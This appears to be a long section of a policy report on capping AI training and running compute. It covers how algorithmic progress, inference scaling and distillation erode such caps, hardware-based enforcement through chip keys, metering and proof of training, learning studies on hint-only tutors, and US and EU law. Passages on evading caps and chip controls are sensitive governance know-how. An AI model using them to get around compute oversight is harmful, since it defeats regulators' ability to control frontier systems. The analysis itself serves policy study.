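| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source | Cap after one year | Cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Aguirre, from image recognition | 4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
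| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 16 times | MIRI | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

At Epoch AI's rate, the cap would fall to the reporting level in two years and to a tenth of that level in three. A hundred H100s, too few to reach Aguirre's reporting speed, could then carry out a forbidden training run in about 116 days. Reaching the original cap would take the same chips more than 300 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so the money needed for a given capability may be falling about 15-fold a year (10 × 1.49).

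All of these rates are uncertain because companies rarely publish their training computation and benchmarks saturate before anyone can follow a trend for long. Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, which would put the three-year cap between 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

A cap may also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design that language models now use. In small experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from applying a few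 old ones at larger and larger scale, and that part would stop growing under a cap.

The evidence comes from runs of at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which the researchers extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>. Epoch AI takes the effect seriously but points out that models improved during the year before its review without much growth in training computation. It thinks better training data is the more likely explanation, and a cap on computation would not prevent companies from improving their data.

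### Thinking longer, working in parallel, learning from a larger model

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) examined the effects of companies using computation to run models instead of training them. Earlier work suggested that a tenfold increase in computation per task can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more computation per task.

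Aguirre's total includes the computation used to produce an answer, but this adds too little to make the cap much more effective. Suppose an ordinary answer from Ord's smaller model takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations. An answer using ten thousand times as many would take 10<sup>18</sup>, which is a millionth of the model's training total and about one second of work for a cluster at the reporting speed. The model would then perform like one at the cap, while its recorded total would be only a thousandth of the cap.

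Such gains are greatest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord warned that they often level off and that raising the plateau takes a lot of research, but companies have been doing that research. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length before answering. Dangerous tasks can also be cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying published fixes that had not yet reached users.

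The speed cap is meant to prevent a different danger, a system working so fast or in so many copies that nobody can keep up. The cap is generous. If one agent needs 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, about a tenth of an H100, a single system could run a million of them within it. More efficient software also increases what each operation achieves. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better chips and better algorithms.

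It is also unclear what counts as one system. Aguirre's cap covers connected networks and software together, but agents can cooperate by sending each other ordinary text, which needs no special connection and can pass between data centres on different continents. Stewart's upper estimate (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. A regulator would have to decide which of them to count as one system.

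Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, is the remaining way around a cap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and used 3% of the computing budget. Most published compute totals count only the student's training. Aguirre's count adds the teacher's training, so a student of a 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model could use only another 10<sup>26</sup> before reaching the cap of 10<sup>27</sup>.

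The same rule would restrain a more powerful method that Ord describes, in which a developer boosts a model with extra computation, trains a new model to match the boosted one without that extra computation, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go this way and in 36 hours overtook the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In October 2025 Ord knew of no company that had made the method work for language models. Every round would add to Aguirre's total, at least for a company that kept honest records. But a company that secretly bought a rival's answers to train on would not know the rival's total, and the rival might not know that its answers were being used for training.

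### The caps beside the models of 2026

By late 2026 the largest models had nearly reached Aguirre's total cap. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the highest estimate for any model and 94% of the cap. The cap was far above existing systems when Aguirre proposed it, but it would have permitted a model that OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity. Training computation for leading models is growing about fivefold a year, so the next record would probably exceed the cap.

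Other leading models are far below the cap. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, some considerably less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These lower-compute models include some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same as Aguirre's reporting level.

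The disclosure worried people who had counted on computation as the basis for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a proposal called Plan A. It would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, many more clusters are large enough. Another participant replied that the word "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more.

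Outsiders cannot settle the matter. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the same forum, had put Mythos 5 at around 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, above the cap. After Anthropic's statement, the same writer was working from 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate. A legal cap would also have to specify how to count operations on short, rough numbers, which chips process faster than long, precise ones. Epoch AI's database counts both kinds equally, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

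Some of the companies are considering a different measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures the result of training, so a company could not get around the limit with a better algorithm, as it could with a limit on operations. But in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stop at the agreed loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its model a better agent.

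### Chips that enforce the rule

Aguirre wanted the hardware itself to enforce the caps. Each AI chip would hold a secret key for signing messages to a "governor". The governor would be the chip's manufacturer unless a government chose someone else, and several governors could share the job so that none could act alone.

A station could verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, allowing for the return journey. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the chip's signing key.

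The chip could also block data exchange with any chip not on an approved list. Training a large model requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, so a short list would keep the cluster too small to train one. This works less well against agents that cooperate through ordinary messages.

Metering would license the chips to perform a fixed number of operations at a time. A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs at most 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day. If each licence covered that many, the governor could shut the cluster down within about a day by not issuing another. A speed limit would apply continuously, through either the approved list or more elaborate controls.

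The fifth function is proof of training, a cryptographic record of the code, data and computation that produced a model. The total cap depends on this record because a meter can show that a cluster performed 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but not whether they went into one forbidden model or ten permitted ones.

The basic security hardware already exists. Most modern phones install only approved software, and Apple can lock a stolen one remotely. IBM and Intel sell processors with extra capacity that customers can unlock later, which is close to metering. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that AI chips already had the features needed for a first version, and that manufacturers could meet many of the requirements through software updates, but a robust version would need new chips. His plan starts with quarterly good-faith estimates and works up to proof of training, which is further off. The full system,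 in which a governor receives reports and grants permission to every large cluster, is still a design.

New chips would spread quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and nobody retired old hardware, chips sold before the change would make up 40% of the world's capacity after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. But better algorithms would make each old chip more useful, and some old chips would be hard to find. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

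Phone security is also an imperfect precedent. A thief has one stolen phone and little time, but a government that wanted to cheat could take apart thousands of its own chips in a laboratory. A cap would therefore probably need inspectors as well as locks, and the inspectors would have to monitor more over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, and concludes that monitoring must either start broad or keep expanding.

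### A backstop for the largest systems

Aguirre did not expect caps on computation to be enough on their own. He called them a "hard backstop" against runaway superintelligence, but conceded that they were unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless they were quite low. He intended his liability rules and safety standards to cover everything below the caps.

A cap on training computation is valuable as a backstop because large models also benefit from better algorithms. Suppose training computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold. A cap would reduce the combined growth in effective computation from 50-fold a year to tenfold, which removes about 41% of the growth measured in powers of ten. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year, the cap removes about 64%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that, on the trend it describes, the largest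 models of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much computation as today's. A cap at 10<sup>27</sup> operations would delay the capabilities of such models by some years.

Reporting may be worth having even if the caps fail. Ord worried that a company could use heavy computation during training to build much stronger models for its own use without the public or lawmakers finding out. Anthropic's figures surprised people who follow the subject closely, which suggests that outsiders know little. Ord also argues for keeping thresholds despite their faults, because the most capable models are still likely to use a great deal of computation. He suggests a lower threshold for models whose further training lets them reason at length, though this would complicate a simple rule.

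A cap does much less to limit misuse. Maiwald and colleagues needed only about one forty-millionth of the total cap to restore their largest protein model's ability to predict viral proteins. Aguirre accepted that a specialised virology system might need stricter rules than its size implied.

Aguirre's plan allows the cap to be lowered as algorithms improve, but the lower it goes, the more existing models it will prohibit. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would now prohibit GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already released. Regulators would have to withdraw it from customers or exempt it, and an exemption would leave that model as the real ceiling. Aguirre himself warned that it is exceedingly difficult to roll back a system after its release.

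## Whether limited tools make people think better

A capability limit reduces what users can do with a tool. Supporters accept that loss partly because they expect people to think better with a limited tool than with an unlimited one, or at least to keep the skills they have. Testing this requires measuring what people produce with the tool, what they can do without it, and how well they judge its advice. The results on these measures often conflict.

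### A tutor that gives only hints

The closest test took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly divided nearly 1,000 pupils into three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. The second had a GPT-4 assistant that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a version designed to give step-by-step hints instead of answers, through hidden instructions that teachers had helped write.

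Pupils with the unrestricted assistant scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-only version scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam. The limit largely prevented the harm, but pupils learned no more with it than with a textbook. Both groups overestimated their progress. The unrestricted group believed they had learned as much as the textbook group, and the hint group believed they had learned more.

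The two assistants differed in more than the hints. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the hint version the correct solutions, whereas the unrestricted one was right only 51% of the time. Most pupils asked the unrestricted assistant for the answer and copied it, so wrong answers may explain some of the harm.

Both versions used GPT-4. The hint version also had the solutions and a rule against giving them away, so it was at least as capable as the other. The experiment is therefore evidence for limiting a tool's behaviour rather than its capability. A tutor has to know how to solve a problem to see where a pupil went wrong, so a capability limit that removed this knowledge could make the hints worse.

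### What later experiments found

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly, but several later studies tested parts of it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ruled out wrong answers as the cause by giving their assistant every solution in advance. In the larger of their two experiments on fractions, adults worked on 11 problems with or without the assistant, then three more on their own. After a session of about 15 minutes, the group that had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group.

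The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so hints may not have caused the difference, though the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the Turkish study and shares a researcher with it. The researchers gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee the same practice software, either with or without an AI tutor that avoided direct answers. Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which made it hard to progress using answers they didn't understand. Under that rule, pupils with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type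 of question they had practised. The result was only marginally significant, but the gain was about as large as the benefit of practising at all.

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, a Technical University of Munich study of 275 programming students, compared a hint-only tutor, ChatGPT and ordinary web resources. It reports that AI improved the students' work on the task but made no significant difference to their understanding.

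Unrestricted AI sometimes helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI a week later, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher than those who had not, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. Contractor and Reyes found a similar average gain across 14 other experiments.

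Time spent on the work helps to explain the disagreement. Both groups of undergraduates spent about the same time on the task, and those with AI used more of it for reading and searching. At home, pupils can use AI to finish sooner. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. When pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Exam scores fell little among pupils who adopted AI but still spent as long on homework as those without it. Pupils chose when to adopt AI, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, but it covers a much longer period.

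### A limit the user can switch off

ChatGPT and several other assistants now offer a study mode, which asks questions and gives hints much like the tutor in the Turkish experiment. The pupils given that tutor in class had no ordinary chatbot to turn to, but a pupil at home who wants the answer can leave study mode or open another assistant.

Many people will probably have AI do the work for them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of those with AI used it mainly to get answers. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that roughly 80% of the pupils who used AI were outsourcing their homework. Contractor and Reyes found better habits. In their study, 61% of AI users only worked alongside the AI, and 9% only had it do the work for them. But those students were in a supervised laboratory and earned more if they did well on the tests.

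Guidance can help even when the full tool remains available. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards better ways of using the same AI, and four raised later scores. However, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026, *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*) reduced requests for ready-made answers in a high-school programming course without significantly improving exam grades. Better habits in using AI may not be enough for pupils who lack the basics.

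A good tutor may also need to be highly capable. *StudentBench* (2026) measures AI tutors by what students can do afterwards without help. It found that AI tutors working without human supervision produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

### When two opinions are worse than one

Outside education, researchers usually ask whether a person and an AI system make better decisions together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was largest on decisions, and the combinations did better at creating content. According to MIT Sloan, combinations tended to work where people outperformed the AI.

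A team can fall short of this standard and still do better than the person would have done alone. The review also covered only experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before people had used systems like ChatGPT for long. It is good evidence about how people used the decision aids of that time, but not about how they use current assistants.

In one well-known case, radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. Autor and Manyika wrote in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that the radiologists' accuracy declined. But the study itself, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), found only that the tool did not improve their performance on average, and a revised version from August 2026 keeps that wording. That is still a poor result for such an accurate tool.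 Giving radiologists more information about the patient did help.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same scan. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and a suspicious shadow on the scan multiplies those odds by four. If the radiologist and the AI both react to that shadow, the odds should rise to 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. A radiologist who counts the two reactions as separate evidence multiplies by four twice and gets 16 to 9, or 64%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

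Later evidence is more encouraging where people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but only 80% of the time if two of them copy the third. People may therefore gain more from a second opinion if they form their own first.

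### More code, less practice

Two studies of programmers show how much the measure of output matters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, while downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

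Neither result shows what the programmers could do without AI. In another experiment, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. Those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who had it do the work. Experience may also matter. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because the senior lawyers could tell which parts of a draft were worth learning from.

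Experts can lose skills they already have. In June 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little recent practice at flying by hand. They stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying, and it crashed. Autor and Manyika compare the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that combines data on direction, pitch, power and speed into one symbol in front of the pilot. Pilots who use the display still fly the plane themselves, so they stay in practice. Airlines have found that pilots who land with these displays have fewer costly tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landing systems do.

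The head-up display is one of the best examples of a limited tool that strengthens its user. Its makers limited what it does, but not how well it does it. Autor and Manyika want such tools used where people still have to take over when the machine fails. They do not claim that these tools are always better, since nobody would benefit from helping to set a lift's speed.

### Amplification and delegation

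Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, tried to turn this distinction into numbers. In "amplification", a person and an AI system do better together than either could alone, and the person's own ability stays the same or improves. In "delegation", the AI does more and more of the reasoning and the person's ability declines. Their main index measures the gain over the better of the two:

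index = (score together − better score alone) / better score alone

In one example, an engineer diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%. The index is (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 0.15. A second measure is the change in the engineer's score between two tests taken without AI, divided by the time between them. Amplification requires a positive index and a second measure of zero or higher.

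Both measures can mislead. Suppose a pupil scores 40 unaided before a course and 58 unaided after relying on AI during it, but would have scored 70 after taking the course without AI. The pupil's unaided score has risen, so the measure shows no harm, even though the score is 12 points lower than it would have been without AI. Detecting that loss requires a control group that takes the course without AI.

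A capability ceiling can also improve the index while making the results worse. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 95% and the two together 93%, the index is slightly negative. If a capped AI that is right 75% of the time replaces the first one, and the doctor and the new AI together reach 85%, the index rises to 0.13 but patients receive more wrong diagnoses.

Di Santi and Florida also report a "structural ceiling", meaning that a person working with AI could not outperform the AI alone. The term does not refer to a limit on the AI's capability. In their simulation, the index stayed below zero across 2,640 combinations of settings, even when they removed the loss of skill. This happened because they had assumed that a person's output with AI was roughly equal to the AI's output alone, so the person could add nothing. When they added a term that let the person's skill increase the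 joint result, the index was positive in 556 of 1,215 runs. The simulation shows how the measures behave under different assumptions, but it cannot show whether real people reach such a ceiling.

### Enhancing the brain instead

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on enhancing human intelligence, thinks software aids are too weak for the problems that matter most. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody can see or understand human thinking well enough to find its faults and share fixes, as programmers do with code. Benson-Tilsen adds that methods that help one person often depend on circumstances their inventor doesn't control, so they are hard to pass on. The overview also calls external software "exobrains" weak and rejects language models with a single "no".

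On this view, people alive today cannot solve the philosophical problems of AGI safety in the time available. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. The preferred method is germline engineering, which means starting a pregnancy from a cell with many genetic variants associated with higher IQ.

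The calculation starts from existing genetic scores, which explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. A score that explains one-ninth of the variation has a correlation with IQ of √(1/9), or one-third. Raising a child's score by ten standard deviations would therefore raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is a very large gain, but less than half of the target for a child of average parents. The estimate assumes that the relationship holds for combinations of genetic variants far more extreme than any researchers have observed.

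Scientists also do not fully know how to give such a cell the chemical markings it needs to develop into a healthy baby, which Benson-Tilsen considers the main technical obstacle. The child cannot consent, and the method is politically contentious.

The main difficulty with biological enhancement is time, since a child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, and adds that delaying AGI helps only if people have a way out of the danger. But Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) cites Yudkowsky's version of the proposal, which assumes that people have already delayed AGI. Biological enhancement would therefore probably need a ceiling or a ban that lasted for decades, so it cannot replace a ceiling. A cap on computing power would not last long enough if better algorithms undermined it within a few years.

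The learning experiments partly support Benson-Tilsen's doubts about software, since even the successful tools produced only modest gains. But the experiments tested ordinary students for minutes or weeks, not leading researchers using tools designed for their problems over years. A society might also benefit from millions of people making slightly better judgements, even if none of them became exceptional thinkers.

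### Approving what a better adviser suggests

Once a system gives better advice than its user could produce, the user has good reason to approve whatever it suggests. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) cites an example from the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which an AI system was 73% accurate at detecting fake reviews and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

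A simple calculation shows when a human check helps. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the system's errors but overturns 4% of its correct answers. The table shows the result for 1,000 decisions.

| | System right 80% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Correct answers the reviewer overturns | 32 | 38 |
| Correct decisions after review | 888 | 942 |
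| Correct decisions without review | 800 | 950 |

This reviewer improves the results only while the system is right less than 93.75% of the time (0.60 / 0.64). Above that level, approving everything is more accurate. A ceiling at 80% would make the review useful again but would reduce correct decisions from 950 to 888. That may be worth it if the reviewer's skill will matter in an emergency, or if the system's rare mistakes are much more harmful than the reviewer's. For most everyday decisions, the people affected would prefer the more accurate system.

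A capability limit may not stop people from approving advice without thinking. The Turkish pupils copied answers from an assistant that was wrong almost half the time, because copying was easier than working through the problem. A weaker system can save just as much effort as a stronger one, and a user who has not learned the subject may not notice that its advice is worse.

The order of work may matter more than the AI's ability. Di Santi and Florida suggest requiring people to make their own attempt before they see the AI's answer, and having the system show its uncertainty, alternatives and evidence. A doctor who records a diagnosis first gets regular practice and can then compare two opinions, and any disagreement is a reason to re-examine the case. This would work with a model of any ability, but it takes extra time with every patient, so a hospital would have to decide that the practice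 was worth the time.

Some decisions, such as what a town should spend money on, have no correct answer. People who approve an adviser's whole plan for such a decision also let the adviser choose the goals, which *Cyborgism* proposed leaving to people. A capability ceiling would do little to solve this problem, because even a limited assistant can suggest a goal that its user accepts for lack of another.

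## Who could enforce a ceiling, and against whom

People often get better results from a stronger tool, at least in the short term, so a company that caps its own product gives some customers a reason to leave. Many developers might accept a ceiling that applied to all of them but refuse to adopt one alone.

### A company that caps its tool alone

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell competing assistants, and each decides whether to keep its product under a ceiling. The table shows invented annual profits in billions of dollars, with Alder's first.

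| | Birch caps | Birch does not cap |
|---|---|---|
| Alder caps | 8, 8 | 3, 12 |
| Alder does not cap | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

If Birch caps its tool, Alder earns 12 without a cap and 8 with one. If Birch does not, Alder earns 6 without a cap and 3 with one. Alder is better off uncapped either way, and so is Birch. They end up with 6 each, less than the 8 they would earn if both capped, because they spend heavily to keep up with each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public, which would not change either company's choice unless the company had to pay for it.

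A government could charge the two companies for selling uncapped tools. If the charge were $5 billion a year, both would do better with a cap. At $3.5 billion, each would cap only if the other did not. A moderate charge can therefore fail almost completely, because the one remaining uncapped product would take most of the customers. Pressure from buyers could have a similar effect. If schools and hospitals insisted on capped tools, one company might serve them while the other sold uncapped tools to everyone else.

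Each company could also promise to keep its cap for as long as the other does. If Birch secretly breaks the promise, it gains $4 billion a year until Alder notices and removes its own cap. Birch then earns $2 billion a year less than when both had caps. Each undetected year takes two years to cancel out, so the promise depends on quick detection. Competition authorities may also treat an agreement between rivals to sell weaker products as collusion.

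This helps explain why companies that won't stop alone still ask for laws. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that President Donald Trump's resistance to more oversight had put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Some of their staff want more. Forrest, a lawyer who hosts a podcast on AI, pointed to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by 1,350 employees of leading AI companies.

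### Duties above a threshold

The European Union and California already have laws for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though the developer can argue otherwise. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including later fine-tuning. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

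| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
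| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Neither law sets a capability ceiling. A company that carries out its duties can release a model of any ability without being fined. But the Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, so it could limit a particular system after examining it. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be trivial to a company in Alder's position, which gains 4,000 times as much by being the only one without a cap.

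The thresholds also cover different models. The available estimate puts GPT-6 Astra above both, but most Claude models released in 2026 are below California's.

### Liability, safe harbours and licences

Aguirre proposes strict liability, enforced through the courts, for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, with a safe harbour for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. A company could then reduce its legal risk by leaving out one of the three properties, and no official would have to set a ceiling for every product.

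Companies would dispute where the safe harbour ends. Suppose a developer sells the biologist's assistant as a passive question-answerer, and the laboratory connects it to a robot that runs experiments overnight. If the robot releases something dangerous, the developer will blame the laboratory for turning a tool into an agent, and the laboratory will reply that the developer sold a model that anyone could connect to a robot. If courts protect the developer, companies can sell powerful models as passive and leave customers to turn them into agents. If courts don't protect the developer, almost no general model will qualify for the safe harbour.

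Liability also makes companies pay too little for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, an average of $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $50 billion, its average loss is at most $50 million a year, or 5% of the harm it risks.

For that reason Aguirre combines liability with permission in advance. His tiers depend on how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree. A system with none would need no licence. A system with one would face rules suited to its use. Developers would have to register a system with two before training it. A system with all three would need approval before training and again before release, with evidence that its makers could control it. Nobody could build one that exceeded his caps on computation.

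Critics of licensing worry about who can afford it. The Free State Foundation (2026), an American free-market think tank, objected to a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have the Department of Energy develop licensing and certification for AI. It argued that established developers might cope with the costs but would fall behind foreign rivals that don't face them, and that start-ups would do worse still. A licence that costs $5 million takes half the revenue of a company earning $10 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Tiers answer much of this objection for firms that build narrow tools. They don't help small firms that want to compete with the leading developers, which may welcome the reduced competition.

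### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves them.

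*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defines superintelligence as any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that equal or surpass human ones across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers any system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

Suppose the biologist uses a leading general model only as a thinking aid, to compare explanations and criticise plans. The model has no tools or internet access, and the biologist decides what to do next. In Aguirre's scheme the model is a tool, because it lacks autonomy. The summary's definition doesn't mention autonomy, so the model would be illegal if its abilities matched human ones widely enough, even if the biologist used it only in this limited way. If it fell slightly short on its own, a programmer could add a scaffold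 in an afternoon, which might well count as an easy modification.

The sponsors described something narrower in public. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders spoke of "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate independently of human control. Casar defined it in a television clip (Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*) as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. The biologist's thinking aid fits neither description.

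The phrase about modification is useful because without it a company could sell a model that needs only a software update to exceed the limit. It also fits the idea that a ceiling must hold under strong elicitation. But "easily" needs a numerical threshold. Researchers have restored much of a model's knowledge of an unlearned subject with 60 training examples, and restored a filtered protein model's missing ability for less than $80 of computing. If both count as easy, a developer could rarely rely on having removed an ability from a model.

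### From the summary to the bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), its definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Beats" is a higher bar than "match or exceed", and "most" is more definite than "a broad range". The sponsors said the pause would cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, the same threshold at which the EU's duties begin.

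Whether a model beats people at "most" tasks still depends on who writes the list. Suppose a model beats people at 90% of short tasks and 20% of long projects. If the list has 60 short tasks and 40 long projects, the model beats people at 62 of the 100 and is illegal. With 40 short tasks and 60 long projects, it beats them at 48 and is legal.

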